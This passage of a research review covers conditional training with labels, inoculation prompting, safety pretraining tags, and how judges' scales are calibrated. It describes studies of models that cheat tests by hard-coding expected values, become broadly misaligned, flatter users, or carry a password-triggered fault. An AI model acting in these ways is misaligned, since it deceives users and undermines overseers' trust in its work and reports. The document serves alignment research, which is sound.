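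Free wording is probably not the main problem, since Luo and colleagues succeeded with short, vague critiques from a judge that had access to the correct answer.

### Good and bad as new tokens

A label can look like a word without carrying that word's meaning for the model. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of text. The researchers used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity, then placed a "good" token before sentences below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. They used the same method to label text for personal information and lines of Python code for style-guide violations.

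These were special tokens, separate from the ordinary words "good" and "bad", and a model trained from scratch doesn't start out knowing what any word means. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes how he and his colleagues added the tokens to pretrained models. They set each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to the average of all the others plus a little random noise. The two tokens therefore started out almost identical, and neither had the meaning of its name.

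Korbak and colleagues compared ways of using a score in training. One method conditioned on the tokens, another imitated every sentence with a weight that grew with its score, and a third weighted each token by its advantage. Conditioning reduced the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The weighted methods brought only slight improvements and did more damage to general ability.

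Conditioning performed best overall, even though its tokens carried less information than the scores because they only marked text as good or bad. But discarding low-scoring text worked better for code style, and several methods matched or beat conditioning on HumanEval, a test of programming ability.

Arbitrary symbols can have a strong effect if the model sees them often enough. In the experiment on personal information, models that saw the tokens throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for models that saw them only in the second half. It also took ten rounds of increasingly effective hostile prompts to raise the score of the models that saw the tokens throughout to the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one round.

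### Does fuller wording help?

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts two answers into the same training text, each with a verdict in words. A typical template begins "A good summary", gives the preferred summary, and then introduces the other as "a worse summary". When the trained model is used, the prompt asks for a good summary. The templates turned existing human ratings into sentences, so the wording added no information about the answers.

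In a test with 75 human evaluators, Chain of Hindsight won 42.3% of summary comparisons against a method that conditions on a label for one answer at a time, and lost 29.6%. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because Chain of Hindsight also showed the model two answers side by side, and the model could learn from the contrast.

Liu and colleagues came closer to this comparison in a second test, where they removed the fuller phrases and kept only a two-valued verdict. Evaluators preferred the version with fuller phrases in 15.1% of comparisons and the simpler one in 10.6%, and called the other 74.3% ties. (The paper's text gives the two preferences as 14.1% and 11.6%.) Both versions beat RLHF by a clear margin. If the simpler version used the words "Good" and "Bad", as the paper's main example does, the test compares short wording with longer wording, and the benefit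 of the longer wording was small.

A more recent comparison also favours plain language. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B to work a requested concept into its replies. One version learned from about 361,000 conversations with an instruction describing the concept. The other learned from nearly the same conversations, but with a SteerLM-style list of short feature names and levels from 0 to 10. A language model then rated, from 0 to 2, how strongly the concept appeared in new replies. The version trained with instructions averaged 1.61 and the version trained with lists averaged 1.13, with almost equal fluency.

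The lists were at a disadvantage, though, because they named related features rather than the concept itself. During training, the researchers also kept only features that appeared in the reply, but at test time there was no reply to check, so the lists contained the four features that best matched the concept's description. Some of the gap must come from these differences in content. The verdicts also concerned subject matter rather than quality.

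Castillo and colleagues also built a different kind of model, which receives feature codes through a separate channel from the start of pretraining. It averaged 1.31 at its strongest setting, higher than the version with lists. Like Korbak and colleagues' tokens, the codes got their meaning through long training.

### Why meaning might matter

Suppose a model sees one new token before the best summaries and another before the worst. Neither token has a meaning before training, so the model at first writes much the same summary after both and must learn the difference from examples alone. The word "Horrible" may already make a bad summary slightly more likely, because the model has seen the word used for bad things in its pretraining text. It has also seen "Excellent" and "Good" in similar contexts, so examples of one label may help it learn the other.

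Luo and colleagues use the same idea to argue for training on critiques, since a pretrained model already knows a good deal about language. Inoculation prompts, which name an unwanted behaviour during training, also depend on the model already knowing what the words mean.

If this explanation is right, words should help most when examples are scarce, and they should help larger models more because those models know more about language. The ALT learning curves fit the first prediction. The Chain of Hindsight results fit the second, since the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning in the smallest models and better in larger ones. That could also be because larger models are better at learning from two answers side by side.

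A word's usual meaning can also be wrong for the task. ALT's toxicity labels were relative, so "very toxic" meant the most toxic fifth of the samples, however mild they were. Even the original GPT-2 wrote nothing toxic in 25 attempts for almost half of the test prompts, and its text became milder with training, so ALT probably labeled many harmless samples "toxic". A model may also have read "nontoxic" mostly in descriptions of paint and glue. Words still did better than numbers in the experiment, but absolute labels might have worked even better.

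### Shuffled and nonsense labels

Researchers could test whether meaning is responsible by changing only the labels and keeping the answers, verdicts and training method the same. They have run experiments of this kind on text classification, in which a model sorts texts into categories.

*The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2023) trained two models on short descriptions of each category, which raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 54.7% to 72.2%. It then replaced the category names with new words that had random embeddings, or shuffled the names so that each stood for the wrong category. According to *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models for Challenging Text Classification* (2024), the correct names worked best, followed by the new words and then the shuffled names. Misleading names can therefore be worse than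 meaningless ones, although all three kinds did better on average than no training.

The harm seems to shrink with more data. *Label Semantic Aware Pre-training for Few-shot Text Classification* (2022) swapped category names in the same way in the training and test data. Accuracy fell considerably, but less when the model had more training examples.

Extra text can help even when it makes no sense. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on answers with explanations, then replaced the explanations with random words. Real explanations worked best, but random words still worked better than no explanation. This matters when comparing ALT with Quark, because an ALT label such as "very toxic" takes up several tokens, while a Quark label takes up one. A good control would use nonsense labels of the same length as ALT's.

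For the summarization task, the test might have five versions.

| Label for the best fifth | Label for the worst fifth | What the model knows about the labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellent" | "Horrible" | Their correct meanings |
| "Horrible" | "Excellent" | Misleading meanings |
| A nonsense string | Another nonsense string | Nothing, but the length matches the words |
| A new token | Another new token | Nothing, as in Quark |
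| "5" | "1" | Their use as grades, if it recognises the scale |

The shuffling has to follow a fixed rule, so that "Horrible" always marks the best fifth. If each summary had a random label, the labels would contain no information about quality, and a poor result would not be evidence about the effect of words. Each version would also need several runs and a judge that had no part in the labelling. Many university labs could run this experiment, since each of the ten training rounds in the original took three to four hours on two A100 GPUs.

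If the meaning of the labels helps the model learn, "Excellent" should outperform the nonsense strings early on, reversed labels should do worst, and the gaps should narrow with more data. If nonsense strings do as well as the correct words, ALT's advantage probably came from its longer labels. If "5" does as well as "Excellent", what matters is whether a label is already meaningful to the model, and developers could use either words or numbers.

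## How does the choice of labels decide which behaviours a model separates?

Suppose a model answers factual questions, sometimes confidently and sometimes with a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but". A judge labels each answer "good" or "bad" based only on whether it is correct.

| Answer | Share of all answers | Share of "good" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Correct and hedged | 0.20 | 0.33 |
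| Wrong and confident | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0.10 | 0 |

Before training, 70% of the answers are confident. Among those labelled "good", 67% are, so conditioning on that label barely changes how often the model sounds confident. This matters because trained models still make mistakes, and "good" gives them almost no guidance on how to word their wrong answers. In theory the conditioned model would make no mistakes, but accuracy gains in practice are far smaller, as they were for the feedback-conditional policy in mathematics.

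Bayes' rule gives the change in any trait $Z$, whether or not the label $c$ mentions it:

$$P(Z \mid c) = P(Z)\,\frac{P(c \mid Z)}{P(c)}$$

Of the confident answers, 57% are correct, compared with 60% of all answers, so conditioning on correctness lowers the share of confident answers from 70% to 67% (0.70 × 0.57/0.60). A trait that no label covers therefore changes only to the extent that it correlates with a label. If two kinds of answer earn a label at the same rate, conditioning on that label leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

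If the judge also labels whether the answer's confidence was "warranted", meaning that the answer was confident and correct or hedged and wrong, the two labels together distinguish all four cases. Suppose the model is right on 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and sounds confident 70% of the time on both, whether or not it is right. Conditioning on "good" leaves its confidence at 70% on both, while conditioning on "warranted" raises it to 95% on the easy questions and lowers it to 37% on the hard ones. The developer has to condition on "warranted" alone, because only a confident answer can be both "good" and "warranted", so a model asked for both labels would learn to sound confident about everything.

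A pair of numbers could make the same distinctions, with (1, 1) for a correct answer whose confidence was warranted, (1, 0) for a correct but hedged one, and (0, 1) for a wrong but hedged one. The gain comes from scoring confidence separately from correctness, not from using language. Adding the two numbers into a single reward would remove that gain, because correct hedged answers and wrong hedged answers would both score 1. ALT's dialogue labels similarly kept harmlessness and helpfulness separate by naming both.

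One practical advantage of verbal labels is that a developer can name a new dimension in a phrase, and a pretrained model may already have learned roughly what that phrase covers.

### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting relies on that knowledge. Suppose a set of coding answers would teach a model to write good Python, but also to cheat by hard-coding the value that the visible test expects. The developer adds an instruction asking for the cheating to every training prompt, leaves the answers unchanged and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The instruction is then left out when people use the model. If the method works, the model has learned to cheat when told to, and to write good Python whether or not the instruction is present.

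This is conditional training with a single label and no judge. The label describes the dataset rather than each answer, and the developer leaves it out when using the model rather than replacing it with a better one.

Two groups published the method in October 2025, both under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*: Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

Tan and colleagues gave the simplest demonstration by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on those unrelated prompts but still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals instead removed the capitals and left the Spanish.

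In a second experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half made the model reply reliably in French, which means the behaviour without a label had become the default.

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on small models in four settings where the data taught a useful skill along with a fault.

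| Model | Training data | Fault | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B base | Python answers that return the tested value | Cheating on tests | Less cheating and more correct solutions; two of four prompts beat the untrained model |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high rating | Rating by ambiance | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
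| Gemma 2B Instruct | Mathematics replies that praise a user who is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced agreement, at a small cost in accuracy |
| Qwen-2-7B base | Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | Four of five prompts beat a safety instruction added only at use |

The coding result is the most surprising, because every training answer was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn syntax and instruction-following from these answers. On clean data, where the instruction described a fault the data didn't have, inoculation did not significantly harm performance on the task itself, though the Reddit model became worse at following instructions.

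### Why the instruction has to fit

An arbitrary label is not enough to separate a behaviour. Tan and colleagues compared four prompts while training on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave well beyond programming. A prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant worked, as did one saying that its code often contained a subtle error. A meaningless string did not work, nor did a placebo worded almost the same as the subtle-error prompt but without any mention of errors. Wichers and colleagues found that telling a coding model not to use C# did much less than asking it to cheat, and that attributing high ratings to food or shoe size did much less than attributing them to ambiance.

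A label can get its meaning from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish text in capitals. As a label, "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish, but "You are Alice" was clearly weaker than asking for capitals.

Wichers and colleagues sketch an explanation in which the fit of a prompt is something a developer can measure. Let $T^*$ be how often the training answers show the fault, and $T_s$ how often the untrained model shows it when given the inoculation prompt. Training under that prompt only has to close the gap between them, and a fraction $k$ of the change carries over to ordinary prompts:

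$$\text{change without the prompt} = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

If an untrained model cheats 10% of the time and 90% of the training answers involve cheating, ordinary fine-tuning would take the model to 90%. If the training prompt already makes the model cheat 70% of the time and $k$ is 0.8, the rate on ordinary prompts rises by only 0.8 × (90 − 70) = 16 points, to 26%. With a prompt that already produced 90%, the rate on ordinary prompts would stay at 10%. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini across 32 combinations of training data, prompt and trait, $k$ was close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes.

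The advice is to try many prompts on the untrained model and choose one that strongly brings out the fault. In four of five cases, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the fault and how well it inoculated was between 0.57 and 0.90.

The theory did not fully explain the fifth case. Qwen-2-7B base, which had no instruction training, did not cheat under any of the prompts. With $k$ near 1, the prompts should have been useless, but they worked. An example of cheating placed in the prompt also inoculated Mixtral well without making it cheat beforehand. So there is probably a second mechanism, in which the model learns the fault but ties it to the words of the prompt (a low $k$). The difference matters to anyone deploying the model, because a fault tied to certain words can come back, unlike one that was never learned.

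### Broad and narrow labels

The insecure-code experiments study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow fault becomes broadly malicious and, for example, promotes anti-human views. Tan and colleagues found it after training on insecure code, reward hacking, and even eccentric tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They suspect that the model detects signs of bad intent in the data and changes its whole character to match.

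If so, training with a broad label should reduce the broad shift, and it did. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts, misalignment fell substantially for all three datasets, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. This result would suit a developer who wanted the model to learn that narrow skill, but removing the insecure code would require a label that names it.

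A narrow label can fail even when it describes something close to the target behaviour. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on mathematics replies that praised the user and agreed with them. When the training prompts asked for praise, the trained model praised users less but still agreed with wrong answers. Among prompts about agreement, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

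A label can also cover more than the developer intended. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both playful and brief, and asking for brevity during training removed the brevity and kept nearly all the playfulness. When the replies were playful and empathetic, asking for playfulness removed both traits. Playful replies tend to be empathetic, so the prompt already produced much of the empathy that training was meant to add. The formula predicts this result. A developer can check for it before training by measuring both the wanted and the unwanted trait under each candidate prompt.

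### What comes back without the label

Leaving a label out doesn't tell the model that the label is false. Castillo and colleagues describe the problem with a model that has read both Wikipedia and Reddit. If nothing states the source, the model in effect infers it from the text so far:

$$P(w \mid h) = P(\text{Wiki} \mid h)\,P(w \mid h, \text{Wiki}) + P(\text{Reddit} \mid h)\,P(w \mid h, \text{Reddit})$$

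where $w$ is the next token and $h$ the text before it. A few Reddit-like sentences can tip the model into writing like Reddit.

The same reasoning applies to an inoculation prompt. A model might give dangerous advice 90% of the time with the prompt and 5% of the time when the text rules it out. If an ordinary request looks 10% like the training context, the model gives dangerous advice 13.5% of the time. If the resemblance is 50%, the figure rises to 47.5%, even though nobody has asked for anything dangerous.

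Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, measured this kind of leakage in six settings, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each setting, 95% of the training answers showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% showed only the wanted one. Ordinary inoculation puts the same label prompt before every answer. The model therefore never sees the wanted trait without the label, and may tie that trait to the label along with the unwanted one.

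Their alternative, stratified inoculation, keeps the inoculation prompt for the mixed answers and gives the clean answers other prompts: plain assistant instructions, irrelevant facts, requests for the opposite behaviour, and instructions to ignore the inoculation prompt. It also repeats the clean answers until they make up a quarter of the training examples.

The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Leakage is the unwanted trait's score under six kinds of prompt that don't ask for it. The wanted trait's score is from a standard assistant prompt.

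| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, all-clean data | Wanted trait, ordinary | Wanted trait, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| French / capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
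| Technical terms / reckless financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Stratified inoculation leaked less than ordinary inoculation in all six settings and usually kept more of the wanted trait. The exception was finance, where the model used fewer technical terms. The clean answers may partly explain this, since a model trained only on them scored 83.1, below the 87.9 for ordinary inoculation.

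Repetition explains only part of the improvement. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also ran ordinary inoculation with the clean answers repeated just as often, so that only the prompts differed. On average, ordinary inoculation still leaked more and kept less of the wanted trait. Mislabelling mixed answers as clean raised leakage substantially, while leaving clean answers under the inoculation prompt had little effect on it. When a developer is unsure about an answer, labelling it as faulty is therefore safer.

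The finance results also show that a label can affect narrow and broad behaviour very differently. Under the standard prompt, ordinary inoculation lowered the score for reckless financial advice only from 89.9 to 76.7. On questions unrelated to the training data, the same method cut the rate of harmful answers from 76.0% to 28.5%, and stratified inoculation cut it to 12.6%, compared with 3.3% for the untrained model.

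Leakage depended on the form of the prompt as well as its meaning. In all three harmful-advice settings, stratified models leaked most under prompts built like the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice". In the French setting, the model responded more to the exact wording of the training prompt than to its meaning. That prompt brought back capitals with a score of 90.6, but other direct requests for capitals scored only 14.0.

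Dymkiewicz and colleagues used this dependence on exact wording to restrict access to the fault. They changed the prompt to instruct the model to show the fault only when a given password was present, and also trained it on clean answers to prompts with wrong passwords. The correct password then produced far more of the fault than any wrong or altered password they tried. A company could delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model.

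### A new word as a label

Ordinary inoculation prompts share words with many harmless prompts, which suggests using a word that appears nowhere else. But a new word has no meaning, and meaningless prompts don't inoculate. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the meaning first. They added a token named after quarantine to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents described AI systems that behave badly in quarantine mode, for research, and well everywhere else. After general chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice. In these conversations, they used a system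 prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the model it was in quarantine mode.

They tested it without the token on new requests for advice and on six tests of broader misalignment. Some test prompts said in ordinary words that the model was in "quarantine", "simulation" or "sandbox" mode.

| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning, no documents about the token | 49% | 41% |
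| With the documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| With the documents, "sandbox" | 38% | 27% |
| With the documents, "simulation" | 43% | 33% |
| With the documents, "quarantine" | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four test prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%, so the cue words did no harm by themselves. The new word was supposed to have no prior associations, but the documents had explained it with ordinary ideas about confinement and testing, which also worked as labels. Developers might well use the word "sandbox" when they deploy a model.

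O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the risky answers in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English and as poetry. All four of these wanted styles carried over to some degree, though capitals and poetry did so less than under ordinary inoculation prompting. Ordinary prompting also reduced risky advice more, and broader misalignment about as much, without any extra documents.

Three control versions tested how much of the effect came from the word's meaning. They taught the model that quarantine mode meant talking about baking, talking about the Golden Gate Bridge, or no change in behaviour. These still lowered risky advice by 9 points and broader misalignment by 13 on average, compared with 32 and 20 for the versions about unsafe behaviour. A good part of the broader improvement therefore needed only a special context that the model could associate with the fault.

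Meaning mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the model was rewarded for dangerous advice that it wrote itself. The three controls failed to keep misalignment inside the token's context. Versions about a single kind of unsafe behaviour (risky advice, rogue AI or misuse by people) slowed the spread but did not prevent it. Only the version that covered all three kept misalignment near zero outside that context in every run. Even with ordinary inoculation prompting, misalignment spread in at least one run. The broad version may have worked because it covered more topics, or simply because its documents were more varied.

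A label can also arise by accident. In another experiment, the reward favoured both dangerous advice and obedience to formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks. After training, adding formatting rules to an ordinary question made the models with the new word noticeably more misaligned. The rules had been present whenever dangerous advice earned a reward, so they had become a second label. Models with ordinary inoculation prompts were barely affected, perhaps because the prompt had already accounted for the fault.

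The method was also hard to tune. In a separate series of runs, increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised the rate of risky advice from 26% to 38%. Settings chosen for the 120-billion-parameter model did not work consistently at 30 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion. O'Brien and colleagues think that too many examples of misbehaviour may obscure the message that misbehaviour belongs only in quarantine.

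### Tags from the start of pretraining

A label introduced after pretraining has to compete with what the model has already learned. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) instead labelled harmful text during the pretraining of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Classifiers rated web pages for harm, and the researchers inserted a special tag at a random 5% of positions in the unsafe ones. Korbak and colleagues had similarly used "good" and "bad" tokens, which the model read before writing text to match. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model also learns to predict the tag. During generation, a search procedure takes several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and chooses among the rest by ordinary probability.

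The researchers also changed the data. To test each version, they put the model through safety training and then harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, and counted how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests added | 25.1% |
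| With moral education texts added | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags as well | About 8% |

Removing a category of behaviour from the data can be worse than labelling it. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without any harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

They also report attack rates of about 8% when tags were used in pretraining and about 30% when they were introduced only during fine-tuning. This comparison seems to overstate the benefit of starting early, because the 8% model appears to have also been trained on the rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons. The drop from 20.0% to 8% is a fairer measure of the tags' contribution.

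A pretraining label can help reduce toxic output without mentioning harm. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels each text with the website it came from. Giving the trained model Wikipedia's address made its writing significantly less toxic, since text from Wikipedia is rarely toxic. The address presumably also made the writing more like an encyclopedia, because a label that only correlates with low toxicity can bring other traits with it.

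All these methods require developers to choose the labels before an expensive training run. If they later want to control a behaviour that no label covers, they may have to repeat the run. Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid this with a set of labels that nobody wrote by hand. They took 65,536 features that an automated analysis had found inside another language model, discarded those that were rare, ubiquitous or unintelligible, and merged the rest into 844 labels with descriptions. For each stretch of training text, a label could be marked present, marked absent or left out. The third option is useful because leaving out a label doesn't have to mean that the trait is absent.

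The labels enter through a separate channel that cannot be altered through the text, which addresses the problem of a model inferring its label from the conversation. Castillo and colleagues trained an attacker to write extra text that would cancel a requested concept. The attacker succeeded for 2 of 37 concepts when the request came through the channel, and for 21 of 47 against a Pythia model trained to take the same kind of request as an instruction in its prompt. A closer comparison used models of about 400 million parameters with the same data and training recipe. After various attacks on its input, the model with the channel still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the concept, while the best ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

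Even with 844 labels, some behaviours are hard to name. To request a new concept, a developer has to find the right combination of labels. Combinations chosen by comparing written descriptions had almost nothing in common with ones fitted to examples of the concept (a similarity of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match), and a trained translator raised the similarity only to 0.41. Labelling also takes a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself, so they labelled less text and went over it nearly ten times.

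## Are verdicts in words better calibrated than numbers?

Verdicts in words are probably not better calibrated than numbers. Judges' scores shift when only the numerical scale changes, but people also disagree widely about what words like "good" and "likely" mean. Calibration seems to depend more on whether the developer has defined what each word or number means.

Calibration means different things for a judge and for the model it trains. A judge is well calibrated if its grades keep the same meaning across answers, raters and tasks. A trained model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One doesn't guarantee the other. For example, a program that marks mathematics perfectly can still train an overconfident model if it ignores the model's stated confidence.

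### Does a 4 always mean the same thing?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, on tasks ranging from detecting toxic language to judging summaries. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which treats the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ as a sum:

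$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how far the item lies above or below it, $\beta_j$ is the rater's general leniency, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. For a single rater, the coefficient estimates the share of the variation that comes from the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

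An intraclass correlation of 1 means that all raters gave identical scores. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater is consistently more lenient than another. If people score three answers 1, 2 and 3 and a judge scores them 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1 and the intraclass correlation is 0.67.

The table compares the people's average score for each item with the models' average.

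| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. But raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study tested the effect of the numerical range. It did not test coarse grades, the number of categories people can use, or verdicts in words. If every rater had formed one judgment and multiplied it to fit each scale, agreement would have been the same on all three scales.

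The best scale also varied by task. Agreement on sentence similarity was highest on 0–100 (0.928, against 0.905 on 0–5), and agreement on open-ended questions from MT-Bench was highest on 0–10 (0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5). These differences may not be reliable, because each benchmark had only 25 items. Agreement varied far more by task than by scale, ranging on 0–5 from 0.517 for MT-Bench to 0.905 for sentence similarity.

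In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more unusual scales. They had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical ranges, including 0.3–0.7 and 0.74–1.48, and converted every score to a 0–100 scale. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average converted score was 97.4 on the 0–5 range, 93.3 on 0–10 and 89.9 on 0.74–1.48. Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of the scores on other ranges differed by more than 10 points from the score on 0–5. Some would presumably have differed by that much even if the judge had used 0–5 both times.

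Round numbers explain some of the largest shifts. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, its most common score, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, its most common score was 5, which converts to 100. The difference may come from the judge's tendency to pick round numbers near the top of a scale rather than from any change in its assessment of the answers.

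Kim and colleagues then told the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, this cut the share of large differences from 64.8% to 3.2% in mathematics, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. The instruction in effect attached a verbal label to one point on a numerical scale, and it worked better in mathematics, where "fully correct" has a clear meaning.

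Unusual scoring ranges usually affected stronger judges less. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

### When an inconsistent scale harms training

Whether such shifts matter depends on how training uses the scores. A judge might score two answers to an easy prompt 0.8 and 0.9, and two answers to a hard prompt 0.3 and 0.6. GRPO normalises scores within each prompt, so the better answer gets the same advantage on both prompts, and the judge's harsher scoring of the hard prompt has no effect.

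Now suppose a program labels every answer above 0.7 "good" and the rest "bad". Both answers to the easy prompt are labeled "good" and both answers to the hard prompt "bad", so a model trained on these labels cannot learn which answer in either pair was better. It may mostly learn to associate "good" with easy prompts.

Reward models trained on comparisons are particularly prone to giving scores that aren't comparable across prompts. InstructGPT's loss uses only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt, so a reward of 2 may not mean the same thing for a poem and a proof. Ranking answers within each prompt before labelling them, as ALT did for summaries, avoids this problem, but "excellent" then means only that an answer was among the best available for that prompt.

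### What readers take the words to mean

Verdicts in words still need a common scale. *Intervals between response choices on a single-item measure of quality of life* reports how older people used the labels "excellent", "very good", "good", "fair" and "poor". The order was as expected, but the spacing was uneven, with the largest gap between "fair" and "good" and the smallest between "very good" and "excellent". A developer who converts these labels to rewards of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would therefore overstate the difference between "very good" and "excellent". Conditional training avoids this problem because it doesn't use distances between labels.

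A label can also cover a wide range of opinions. In a healthcare survey described in *Designing questionnaires*, each label corresponded to at least four points on a 0–10 scale. When a question about nurses offered only three labels, 80% of respondents chose the best one, while 48% gave the best score on the numerical version.

People often disagree about how likely a word like "probably" means. *Quantifying the qualities of language* (Hancock and Volante, 2020) describes an American intelligence study in which airmen gave "probably" values from 20% to 85%. The paper's own survey of 326 people, mostly undergraduates, also found large differences between readers. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews found that individuals use such words fairly consistently but differ a lot from one another, although other studies found that a person's reading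 also changes with context. A single judge might therefore use verbal labels more consistently than a panel.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put a number on eleven expressions of probability. The models' average ordering matched that of people, but most of their values were somewhat higher. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models.

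Numbers avoid this ambiguity, but they can still be poorly calibrated. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's numerical probabilities are often overconfident compared with what actually happens. For example, someone may say they are 90% sure of claims that turn out to be right only 70% of the time.

### Why rewarding correctness permits confident guessing

Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of answering correctly and states a confidence $q$. If it gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is $p$, whatever $q$ is. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1 whether the model calls it a guess or a certainty. Saying "I don't know" also gets a reward of 0, so guessing is always at least as good.

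This reward doesn't directly favour high confidence, but confidence can rise as a side effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and found that its average confidence on a mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and that its overconfidence also increased. They attribute this to the reward's tendency to concentrate probability on a single answer.

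Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A correct answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. Weighting these by their chances gives the expected reward:

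$$p\,[1 - (1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. The reward still favors better answers, because the maximum expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$.

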